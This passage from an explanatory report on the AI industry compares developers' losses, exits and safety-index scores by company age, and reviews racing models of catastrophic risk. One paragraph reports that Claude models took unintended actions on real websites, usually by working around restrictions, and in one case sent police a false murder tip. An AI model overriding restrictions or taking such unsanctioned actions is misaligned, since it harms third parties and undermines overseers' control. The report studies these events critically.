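The revenue figures are not fully comparable because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. This accounting difference is much too small to explain the difference in margins.

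OpenAI lost about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, down from $1.50. Its total adjusted loss still grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, so it was getting closer to covering its costs while needing more money each quarter. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). An operating loss also differs from cash spent, so dividing OpenAI's bank balance by $10.9 billion would not show how many quarters it has left.

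Anthropic is closer to covering its costs. Before adjustments, it lost $567 million in the third quarter after making a profit of $974 million in the second. The company attributed the loss mainly to the high price of computing bought on short contracts. It also recorded $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations, which required no cash at the time.

At the end of September Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. In November it raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Together these come to about $228 billion, which would cover losses of $567 million a quarter for a century.

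That calculation makes Anthropic look much safer than it is, because the company has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about $90 billion a year, while annual revenue at the third quarter's rate would be $68 billion. Anthropic can make the payments if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep lending. If neither happens, its fixed commitments could get it into trouble much faster than the café in the earlier example, which could close at any time.

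Capital is going mostly to the largest developers, through the stock market. Anthropic's share sale raised more than four times the combined amount that Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab have raised or are reportedly raising. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, raised about $75 billion in June, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI is preparing its own listing. A listing extends a company's honeymoon, but the company must then publish its accounts every quarter, so investors can see trouble earlier.

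### What an exit does to safety work

When an ordinary start-up closes, its customers find another supplier, but an AI developer leaves behind models that people may still be using and promises about how it would manage them. There is little public evidence about what happened to safety staff in the four exits, but the cases show some ways an exit can interrupt safety work.

In a hiring deal, the buyer chooses which employees to take. About 30 of Character.AI's roughly 130 employees went to Google with the founders. The rest kept running an app with millions of users, many of them teenagers, without some of the people who understood its models best. The company had to rely more on models that other developers had trained, and its staff had not seen those models' weaknesses emerge during training.

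Two months after the deal, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with several families. The reduced company could evidently still make its product safer, and Google did not avoid the lawsuits by taking a license instead of buying the company. But the boy died before the deal, so the case does not show that losing the founders made the app more dangerous.

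The xAI merger provides even less evidence. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that a former engineer, Devin Kim, sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026, alleging that xAI had fired Kim for raising safety concerns. Kim left in September 2025, about five months before SpaceX took over, according to Сизов's *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (2026). Even if a court accepts the allegation, it will be evidence about xAI as an independent company, not about the effect of the merger. The suit does show that a new owner may have to answer for safety decisions made before it took over.

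Voluntary commitments are easier to lose than legal claims. Inflection was one of seven companies that made safety commitments at the White House in July 2023. In May 2024, two months after most of its staff had left, it signed another set in Seoul, promising to publish a plan for managing severe risks from its frontier models. By then Inflection was turning to business software, so it had little frontier work for the promise to cover. Its former researchers now worked for Microsoft, which had signed both sets of commitments, so Inflection's exit probably did little harm. If Microsoft had signed neither, the researchers could have continued the same work without any commitments.

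The problems raised by a closure would depend on how the developer had released its models. A company that runs its models only on its own servers can switch them off. Thinking Machines Lab announced in *Inkling* (2026) that anyone could download the model's full weights, the numbers produced by training, which are enough to run it. If the company closed, those copies would still work, but nobody would be responsible for warning users about newly discovered flaws or releasing corrected versions. The same is true of the models whose weights Mistral and DeepSeek have released.

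If a company went bankrupt, any model weights it had kept private would be among its most valuable assets. Creditors would want to sell them to the highest bidder, who might not keep the original restrictions on their use. Until the sale, someone would have to protect the weights from theft while the company was laying off staff and had little money for security. No company in the table has gone through this, so nobody knows whether a bankruptcy court would treat a dangerous model differently from other assets.

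## Do newer AI developers have weaker safety routines?

Some newer AI developers have weaker safety routines, but their age is probably not the main reason. In the most detailed comparison of developers' safety practices, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which all started in 2023, received the three lowest scores of 2026. But Anthropic, which is only two years older, received the highest, and earlier editions show little or no link between age and score.

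### Roles, routines and ties in an AI company

Suppose a safety team discovers, two days before a launch, that the new model gives usable advice on growing a dangerous virus. In a company where people have not yet learned their roles, the head of research may assume that the chief executive will decide whether to delay, while the chief executive assumes that the safety team has already approved the launch. In a mature company, everyone would know which person or committee could stop the release.

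A developer's main safety routines are evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. Running them well takes practice. Testers who prompt a model poorly may conclude that it can't do something dangerous when a more skilled user could get it to. A team that has never delayed a launch may not have decided which results would justify a delay. Incident procedures also need practice. A new company can write down whom to call if a model starts attacking websites, but it won't know whether the plan works until it has held a drill or had a real emergency.

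Developers also need outsiders to check their work, including private testing firms and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. A developer that has worked with a tester before can send its next model under the existing agreement. A new developer has to negotiate access, confidentiality and security, perhaps in the few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

Outsiders mostly have to judge developers' safety routines from two kinds of documents. A safety framework is a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and the safeguards it will add if it finds them. A system card, also called a model card, reports the tests on one model. Both are imperfect evidence. For example, a company could quickly copy a competitor's framework and never follow it.

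### Nine companies by age and score

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, has published safety grades for developers since 2024. The table lists each developer's founding year beside its result in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Scores run from 0 to 4.3. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the table uses the parent company's founding year.

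| Company | Founded | Rank by age | Overall score | Rank by score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 6 | 2.66 | 1 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 4 | 2.28 | 2 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1998 | 1 | 2.01 | 3 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 2004 | 2 | 1.32 | 4 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 2019 | 5 | 0.88 | 5 | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | 3 | 0.87 | 6 | F | D- |
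| xAI | 2023 | 8 | 0.65 | 7 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | 8 | 0.47 | 8 | F | F |
| Mistral | 2023 | 8 | 0.33 | 9 | F | F |

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if the oldest company scores highest, the second oldest scores second highest and so on, −1 if the order is exactly reversed, and about 0 if age and score are unrelated. If d is the difference between a company's two ranks and n is the number of companies, the correlation is approximately

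1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

The squared differences in the table add up to 48, of which Anthropic contributes 25. The rank correlation is 1 − 288/720 = 0.60, or 0.59 after correcting for the three-way tie in 2023. Older companies tend to score higher, but with only nine companies, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about one time in ten.

The result also depends on how old we consider Google and Meta to be. Google bought DeepMind, founded in 2010, and merged it with another research group in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Meta opened its first AI lab in 2013 and moved its main AI work into a new unit in 2025.

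| How Google and Meta are dated | Google | Meta | Correlation between age and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By parent company | 1998 | 2004 | 0.59 |
| By original AI lab | 2010 | 2013 | 0.51 |
| By current AI unit | 2023 | 2025 | 0.27 |

None of these dates is fully correct. Stinchcombe's points about roles and trust concern the people who work together, which is a reason to use the date the current unit was formed, especially at Meta, where many researchers were recent hires. But a new unit inherits lawyers, security staff and government contacts from its parent, as a supermarket branch inherits suppliers.

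Whichever dates we use for Google and Meta, the link comes entirely from the three companies founded in 2023: xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Without them, and with the others dated by parent company, the correlation among the remaining six is −0.31, so the older ones tend to score a little lower. This could mean that newness matters only for about three years, which would resemble the early figures from trucking. If scores were unrelated to age, the three youngest companies would take the last three places only once in 84 times. However, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral may have low scores for three different reasons.

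The link with age is slightly weaker in the two areas closest to safety routines, at 0.45 for risk assessment and 0.48 for safety frameworks. This is because xAI got better grades in both than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are four and fourteen years older.

### How the institute grades companies

The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026. The indicators cover six areas: risk assessment, safety frameworks, current harms, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Six academics and the head of an advocacy group then graded companies in the areas they knew best. They used fixed standards rather than comparing companies with each other, and each grader decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades.

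The numerical scores are more reliable than the letter grades. OpenAI's score of 2.28, for example, is a C in the index's main table but a C+ in its text.

The biggest limitation is that the panel works mainly from what companies publish, so it often can't tell a company that does little testing from one that tests but doesn't report it. The institute also sent every company a survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, but none of the three youngest companies did. Their low scores may therefore partly reflect poor communication, which is a common weakness of new organizations but less dangerous than poor testing.

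The publisher is not neutral either. The web page for *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), which announced the previous edition, also advertises the institute's multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation and its Statement on Superintelligence. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators are whether a company has endorsed that statement and whether it answered the institute's survey. If all ten indicators had equal weight, these two could change a company's overall score by at most about 0.14, which is too little to affect most of the ranking.

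A shared outlook among the panelists may matter more. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of them have serious concerns about advanced AI. Such a panel will probably grade every company severely, which wouldn't change the order, but the order could change if only some companies share the panel's worries. For example, the index criticizes Mistral's leaders for playing down extreme risks. But existential safety makes up only a sixth of the score, and Mistral also failed in four of the other five areas.

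Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes developers who release their models' weights and let business customers add whatever safety controls they need. This may explain some of Mistral's low grade for current harms, because a model without added controls will do worse on safety tests. It doesn't explain why Mistral lacks a safety framework, since Meta published one in February 2025, when it was still releasing the weights of its main models.

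A second index, which uses a different method and measures only transparency, gives a similar result. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a developer discloses its training data. The correlation between age and rank is about 0.50, but it drops to 0.36 without IBM, which was founded in 1911 and scored 95. xAI and the image company Midjourney had the lowest scores, at 14 each. Writer and AI21 Labs, start-ups founded within the past decade, scored higher than Google, Amazon and Meta.

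Writer, AI21 Labs and IBM all sell mainly to businesses. Corporate buyers often want documentation before they sign a contract, so selling to them may help a young company develop good habits quickly. Wan and colleagues also found that companies can lose those habits. Mistral's score fell by 37 points between 2024 and 2025, to less than a third of what it had been, although stricter indicators caused part of any fall.

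### Scores since 2024

If safety routines developed mainly with time, the youngest companies should have been catching up. The table shows scores from the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the summer edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2025), the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the 2026 edition. The last row gives the correlation between company age and score, using the parent company's age for Google and Meta.

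| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
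| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |
| Correlation with age | 0.03 | 0.27 | −0.04 | 0.59 |

Age and score were not correlated in December 2025. Seven months later they were fairly strongly correlated, partly because the institute had added Mistral. Even without Mistral, the correlation would have risen to 0.44, because Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A correlation that shifts this much when two companies change rank is weak evidence about the effect of being new.

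Developers' scores also didn't simply improve with experience. Between the first edition and the latest, xAI aged from about one and a half years to about three, and its score fell slightly. The scores of OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each rose by between 0.46 and 0.96. The indicators and the panel changed between editions, so small changes in score mean little, but the gap between xAI and the leaders clearly widened.

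Part of xAI's latest fall may reflect what it disclosed, since 2026 was the first year it did not answer the survey. Its grades dropped in four of the six areas. Meta's rise is easier to interpret because the company published more detailed accounts of risks and ran more evaluations, and the panel noticed a different attitude after a change of leadership. Meta was evidently still acquiring basic safety routines more than twenty years after its founding.

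### Who publishes a safety framework

Safety frameworks are so recent that no company had a long head start. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first one to September 2023, when Anthropic, then less than three years old, adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, then eight, followed that December. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025.

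METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published frameworks. They range from Microsoft and Amazon to Magic, a coding start-up founded in 2022. So a young company can produce a framework, and the largest companies were no faster to do so. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI, the newest well-known developers, are not on the list. But the list predates some 2026 revisions and Thinking Machines Lab's first model, so their absence is weak evidence.

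Mistral and Z.ai promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute, neither had done so two years later. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had none either. Of the four companies without a framework, Mistral and DeepSeek were founded in 2023, and the other two are older.

The frameworks vary considerably in content. Anthropic's names a responsible officer and provides for outside reviews. xAI (2025) published its Risk Management Framework in August 2025, when it was about as old as Anthropic had been when it published its first. xAI's framework covered malicious use and loss of control and included numerical thresholds, which most frameworks still lack. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, nevertheless argued that it would reduce risk very little.

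### xAI's record

xAI's history includes most of the weaknesses that Stinchcombe's argument would predict. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, describes. Dan Hendrycks, an outside adviser to xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. A safety researcher at Anthropic, a competitor, called the omission "reckless". Google and OpenAI had also released models before their system cards were ready, though they had published some safety information for most of their strongest models.

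The day before that launch, an earlier version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler. After the launch, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. xAI apologized for the first incident and changed the model's instructions after the second. The company seems to have found both problems only after release, though better evaluations might have caught them earlier.

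xAI's paperwork then improved. The company published its first model card in August 2025, and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers biological, chemical, cyber and manipulation risks as well as loss of control. A newer framework from xAI (2026) took effect on June 30, 2026, too late for the July index. It makes evaluations a condition of release and says that xAI assigns "risk owners". But it still names no person or committee with the power to stop a release, which was one of the panel's main complaints about the previous version. It also borrows much of its terminology from the European Union's code of practice, so the improvement may be due more to regulation than to experience.

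Better documents did not prevent xAI's worst incident. In the winter of 2025–26, users of the social network X used Grok to "undress" women and children in photographs. The North Carolina Department of Justice cites a count of 4.4 million images in nine days, at least 41% of which (about 1.8 million) were sexualized images of women. xAI took measures that seemed to reduce the number of such images, but 35 attorneys general then demanded further action, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026).

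In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, xAI's new owner. According to *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok* (O'Shei, 2026), the states accuse the company of knowingly failing to block such images while advertising strong protections. Virginia's complaint cites an estimate of about 23,000 images depicting children. The courts have not yet ruled, but the scale of the problem shows that xAI's safeguards were inadequate.

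The company has also lost many of the people who might have built better safety routines. Half of its twelve founders had left by February 2026, including Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety (Nolan, 2026, *X-odus*). Departures like these can make an organization new again in Stinchcombe's sense, because the replacements have to learn their roles and earn their colleagues' trust.

Former employees gave a different explanation. According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, one told The Verge that xAI had "zero safety whatsoever" and that Musk saw safety measures as censorship. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, the engineer suing the company, claims he was fired shortly before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety. Musk responded to the criticism that safety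 was everyone's job, and xAI says on its *Trust & Safety* page that it actively hires safety researchers.

Kim's claims remain unproven, and former employees may have grievances. If the claims are right, xAI's problem was a decision by its owner more than a shortage of time, and the same decision would have weakened safety at a company of any age.

### The case against the established developers

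Unclear authority is not limited to new companies. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, outsiders can't tell which body could halt a release without top executives' agreement. Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases. Unclear authority is the best example of an unsettled role, and a company's age seems to help very little with it.

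The established developers have stronger outside ties. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 tested by the British and American government institutes and by private specialists, and the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The grading evidence includes nothing comparable for DeepSeek's or Mistral's latest models. But OpenAI disclosed that its outside tests finished only after many of its own staff had started using the model, so any danger from that early use would have arisen before the tests were complete. The panel also found almost no fully independent review of any company's safety evaluations.

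AI developers have not become more likely to keep their most important safety promises as they have gained experience. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each said in some form that they would pause if a model became too dangerous to handle safely, and all four have since weakened or dropped that promise. Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors do. The original commitment, which was the central promise of the industry's first safety framework, lasted less than two and a half years.

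A developer can argue that pausing alone would only let a less careful competitor take the lead. If so, an unconditional promise would do more harm than good, but that was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Outsiders now have less reason to trust any framework, since a company may rewrite it just when following it would put it at a disadvantage. Hannan and Freeman's account would class this as a failure of reliability, and older organizations are supposed to be more reliable.

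Anthropic's incident record is also worse than its ranking suggests. In October 2026, the company reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Usually the model had worked around a restriction. In one case, according to Fortune, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called unacceptable. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

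The two-month delay is a weakness in an incident routine, but the report is also evidence of a strength, because Anthropic looked for these actions and published what it found. xAI and DeepSeek reported fewer such incidents, but they may not have had fewer. Airline violation counts have the same problem, since airlines that inspectors visit more often accumulate more violations.

In November 2026, more than 1,000 people, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it. The Center for AI Safety, which organized the statement, also objects to the weakened pause commitment. The center has had ties to a competitor, since Dan Hendrycks, one of its directors, was advising xAI on safety in 2025. The criticism may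 still be right, and the July index included similar points while ranking Anthropic first.

Anthropic says it would support a slowdown if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped together under verifiable terms. This addresses the criticism that the company opposes any pause, but not that it is racing in the meantime.

The statement and the index are compatible, because the index grades how carefully companies work rather than how much harm they could do, and better routines don't always mean less danger. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, which a weaker model could not have done. Suppose one developer's safeguards stop 99% of attempts at misuse and another's stop 90%. If each successful attempt with the first developer's model does twenty times as much harm, the first developer still causes twice as much harm from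 the same number of attempts.

### Founders, size, country and leadership

Anthropic may do well partly because its founders already had relevant experience when the company was new. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, and Daniela Amodei, its vice president of safety and policy, left in 2020 and started Anthropic with several colleagues. They had already trained large models together and worked on making them safe. The law firms Phillips studied had a similar advantage when their founders came from an established local firm.

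But experience at an established AI developer doesn't guarantee good safety routines. Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, and several of xAI's had worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. What founders did in their old jobs may matter more than where they worked. Someone who trained models at Google would bring excellent training routines, but perhaps no experience deciding whether a model is safe to release. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, so it had no AI developer to inherit safety routines from. This explanation fits the nine companies reasonably well, but it's easy to come up with one that fits after seeing the scores.

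Size explains less, since Anthropic already ranked first in December 2024, when it was far smaller than Google or Meta, and Alibaba Cloud belongs to one of China's largest companies. xAI had raised more than $35 billion before its merger, so it could have afforded a large safety team. DeepSeek and Mistral have had much less money, so a shortage of staff is more plausible there, but writing and publishing a safety framework costs very little compared with training a model.

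Country matters more than age, at least for the scores. The three Chinese companies average 0.74 and the five American ones 1.78, counting Google DeepMind as American. Chinese developers follow binding national rules on matters such as security assessments and labeling, so they may see less reason to publish voluntary commitments. The panel received a summary of these rules but still had fewer documents to grade from the Chinese companies. DeepSeek's low score therefore partly reflects its country, not just its age. Among the five American companies, the correlation between age and score is only 0.10.

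Leadership seems to explain the largest differences, though it is also the hardest factor to measure. Mistral's leaders have publicly played down extreme risks, while Anthropic's founders started the company partly because of those risks. Meta's practices improved after its leadership changed. Nine companies are too few for any statistical method to separate at least five possible explanations.

Comparing companies at the same age at least removes one of these factors. Anthropic scored 2.13 in December 2024, when it was less than four years old, while xAI scored 0.65 and Mistral 0.33 at about three. The difference between Anthropic and xAI is larger than the difference between xAI and Google DeepMind, whose parent company is 25 years older than xAI. New developers may find safety routines harder to build than established ones do, but they vary so much that a company's age is a poor guide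 to whether it has built them.

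## Should the entry of new AI developers be encouraged or discouraged?

The case for open entry is stronger for everyday harms than for catastrophes. A careful newcomer can take customers from careless rivals, but if one failure anywhere can cause a disaster, every additional developer raises the risk. In most models of an AI race, extra rivals also make all the developers less careful. A reasonable compromise is to let newcomers in on condition that outsiders test their most capable models. The laws in California and New York instead put their heaviest duties on companies with large revenues, so a young company can train a frontier model long before those duties apply.

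### How much harm one entrant adds

Some harms grow with use. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice once in 10,000 conversations does more harm the more people talk to it. Suppose an entrant takes a share s of all use, and each use of its models does r times as much harm as a use of its competitors' models. If total use stays the same, the industry's harm changes by a factor of

(1 − s) × 1 + s × r = 1 + s(r − 1)

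New trucking companies have roughly twice the crash rate of older ones. If a new AI developer also had twice the usual risk and accounted for 5% of use, it would add 5% to the industry's harm. One with half the usual risk and 20% of use would reduce the harm by 10%. Even a developer with a small share could have a large effect, since one with 2% of use and 50 times the usual risk would nearly double the total.

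A single failure could cause a catastrophe. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance of causing one over some period, and their failures are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. A sixth developer with a 2% chance raises it to 1 − 0.99⁵ × 0.98, or 6.8%. Even if the sixth developer's chance were only 0.1%, the total would rise to 5.0%. In this calculation, a newcomer can reduce the danger only by driving out a riskier company or by making the others more careful. To offset the entrant with a 2% chance, each of the other five would have to cut its own risk from 1% to about 0.6%.

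The combined risk depends heavily on whether developers' failures are independent. Developers use similar methods, so a flaw that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat everyone's. If the failures overlapped completely, five developers at 1% would together have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the sixth would raise it to 2%.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also argues that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome, a problem called the unilateralist's curse. If each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe to release, the chance that at least one releases it is 41% with five developers and 47% with six. The paper also cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, including several programs run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But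 few such programs have the money to train a frontier model, so a catastrophe could start in far fewer places than the survey's count suggests.

### The racing model

These calculations hold the other developers' behavior fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how an extra rival could change that behavior.

In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

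Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the cut gains it εse/µ. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

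s = µ/(en)

or at full safety if this is more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, so it grows with the number of teams. In a crowded race each team is unlikely to win anyway, and so has less to lose by taking risks.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster in each case, calculated from their formulas with e set to 0.5. A team can gain a lot by cutting corners when µ is 1, but skill matters much more when µ is 5.

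| µ | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 6 | 67% | 76% | 72% |
| 5 | 2 | 0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 21.9% |
| 5 | 6 | 0% | 1.7% | 25.5% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk. It can lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill level, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Even in that case, adding a sixth team undoes some of the benefit.

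When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e. If the leader has a capability of 0.8 and the runner-up 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. A newcomer at 0.3 changes nothing, but one at 0.7 halves the lead and raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%. In this model, a new developer far behind the frontier doesn't affect the risk, so a policy on entry should concentrate on the few that catch up.

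The model treats every team alike, so its result does not depend on immature routines, and a rival founded fifty years ago would add as much danger as one founded last month.

### What later models change

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so powerful AI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. If there are enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect the result to do more harm than good, because a firm that quit would lose its chance of winning and still suffer from a catastrophe caused by another firm.

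Below that number, giving each firm more money reduces the risk of disaster, and above it, more money increases the risk. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and progress.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how the chance of catastrophe changes with the number of developers in the AI race. The model starts from a 75% chance with three developers, a figure from an illustrative example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The chance is 53% with two developers and 81% with four or five. The third developer adds 22 percentage points and the fourth adds 6. The fifth adds nothing because, with four, each developer already puts as much computing into research as the model allows. These results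 assume that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each developer adds its own danger instead, developers may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five developers.

If this is roughly right, keeping out a sixth developer would do little to slow a race that five have already started. The better argument against entry would then be the direct risk of adding one more place where something can go wrong. But the percentages depend heavily on the starting assumptions, and nobody has measured how real developers respond to a new rival.

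Rivals may also restrain each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If running ahead of safety carries little risk, both firms race. If the risk is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can pace themselves without any government. Hidden progress makes this harder, because a firm that cheats can build up a larger lead before its rival responds. In the older model, knowing more about rivals generally increases the danger, because teams choose their safety level once and can't react to each other afterwards. Real developers can react, which favors openness, but watching each other gets harder as the number of firms grows.

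Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that competition can also make companies too slow to release products. In their model, releasing a product reveals whether the technology is safe, so each of two companies may wait for the other to take the risk. The companies are more likely to release too early when being first brings a large advantage and when their technologies are similar. An entrant with a different method may therefore do less to encourage a rush than one that copies its rivals.

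Models of an AI race also differ in whom they assume a disaster harms. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in the racing model hurts every firm equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), which uses a different model, the risk falls on the developer that skipped the precautions. The first assumption fits a loss of control over AI, and the second fits a scandal that ruins one company. A developer that expects to suffer most of the harm from its own failures has a stronger reason to be careful, however many rivals it has.

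New developers also usually start behind established ones. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested human participants, and the result in its title suggests that entrants will be tempted to cut corners on safety to catch up. But people playing a simplified game may behave differently from a company that has lawyers and a reputation to protect.

### The case for more developers

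*Beyond Monoliths* (2025) argues that the economics of frontier AI favor a few dominant companies, which would take most of the profits and influence and have little reason to pay for safety research that slows them down. Government limits on entry would make this worse.

The market for models is not very concentrated so far. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of the industry's supply chain, measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all market shares in percent, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, the index was about 1,150, as it would be with nearly nine equal competitors. That probably understates concentration, because OpenRouter doesn't count people who use ChatGPT or another chatbot directly. The same analysis found that three companies hold 63% of the cloud computing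 market. New model developers would not weaken those three companies' position much, since most newcomers have to rent computing power.

*Protection for incumbents.* Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow among critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the market. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has also warned that powerful incumbents could capture the regulator. Bueno de Mesquita explains AI companies' requests for rules more generously. A company that wants to be careful may support rules that bind everyone because they reduce the pressure to keep up with careless rivals. The two motives can coexist, so it's more useful to consider how a proposed rule would affect newcomers than who supports it.

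If Hannan and Freeman are right about inertia, an industry with bad safety habits will improve mainly when better companies replace the old ones. Meta's rising safety scores are a single counterexample.

*Safer entrants.* Some founders, including those of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, start a company partly to make AI safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer could make the race safer by encouraging private developers to slow down. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, Switzerland is pursuing a similar approach.

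Whether a safer entrant helps depends on how it affects other developers. If the careful newcomer, with its 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, leads the other five to cut their risk from 1% to 0.9% each, the total risk falls from 4.9% to 4.5%. If it makes them hurry and their risk rises to 1.1% each, the total rises to 5.5%. Anthropic may have had both effects. It published the first safety framework and several competitors followed, but it also became one of the strongest competitors. We can't observe what OpenAI and Google would have done without it.

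In Gan's model, one developer's restraint has a limited effect. If one of the three developers slows down drastically, the other two cut the share of their computing they use for research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to 57%. That is only 27% of the reduction that a common rule for all three would achieve. This result is also for an existing developer that becomes cautious, which should help more than the entry of a cautious fourth developer.

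A government also cannot decide which companies may enter the market based on their founders' intentions, because anyone can announce a safety mission, and intentions can change once investors want a return.

### Admitting entrants on conditions

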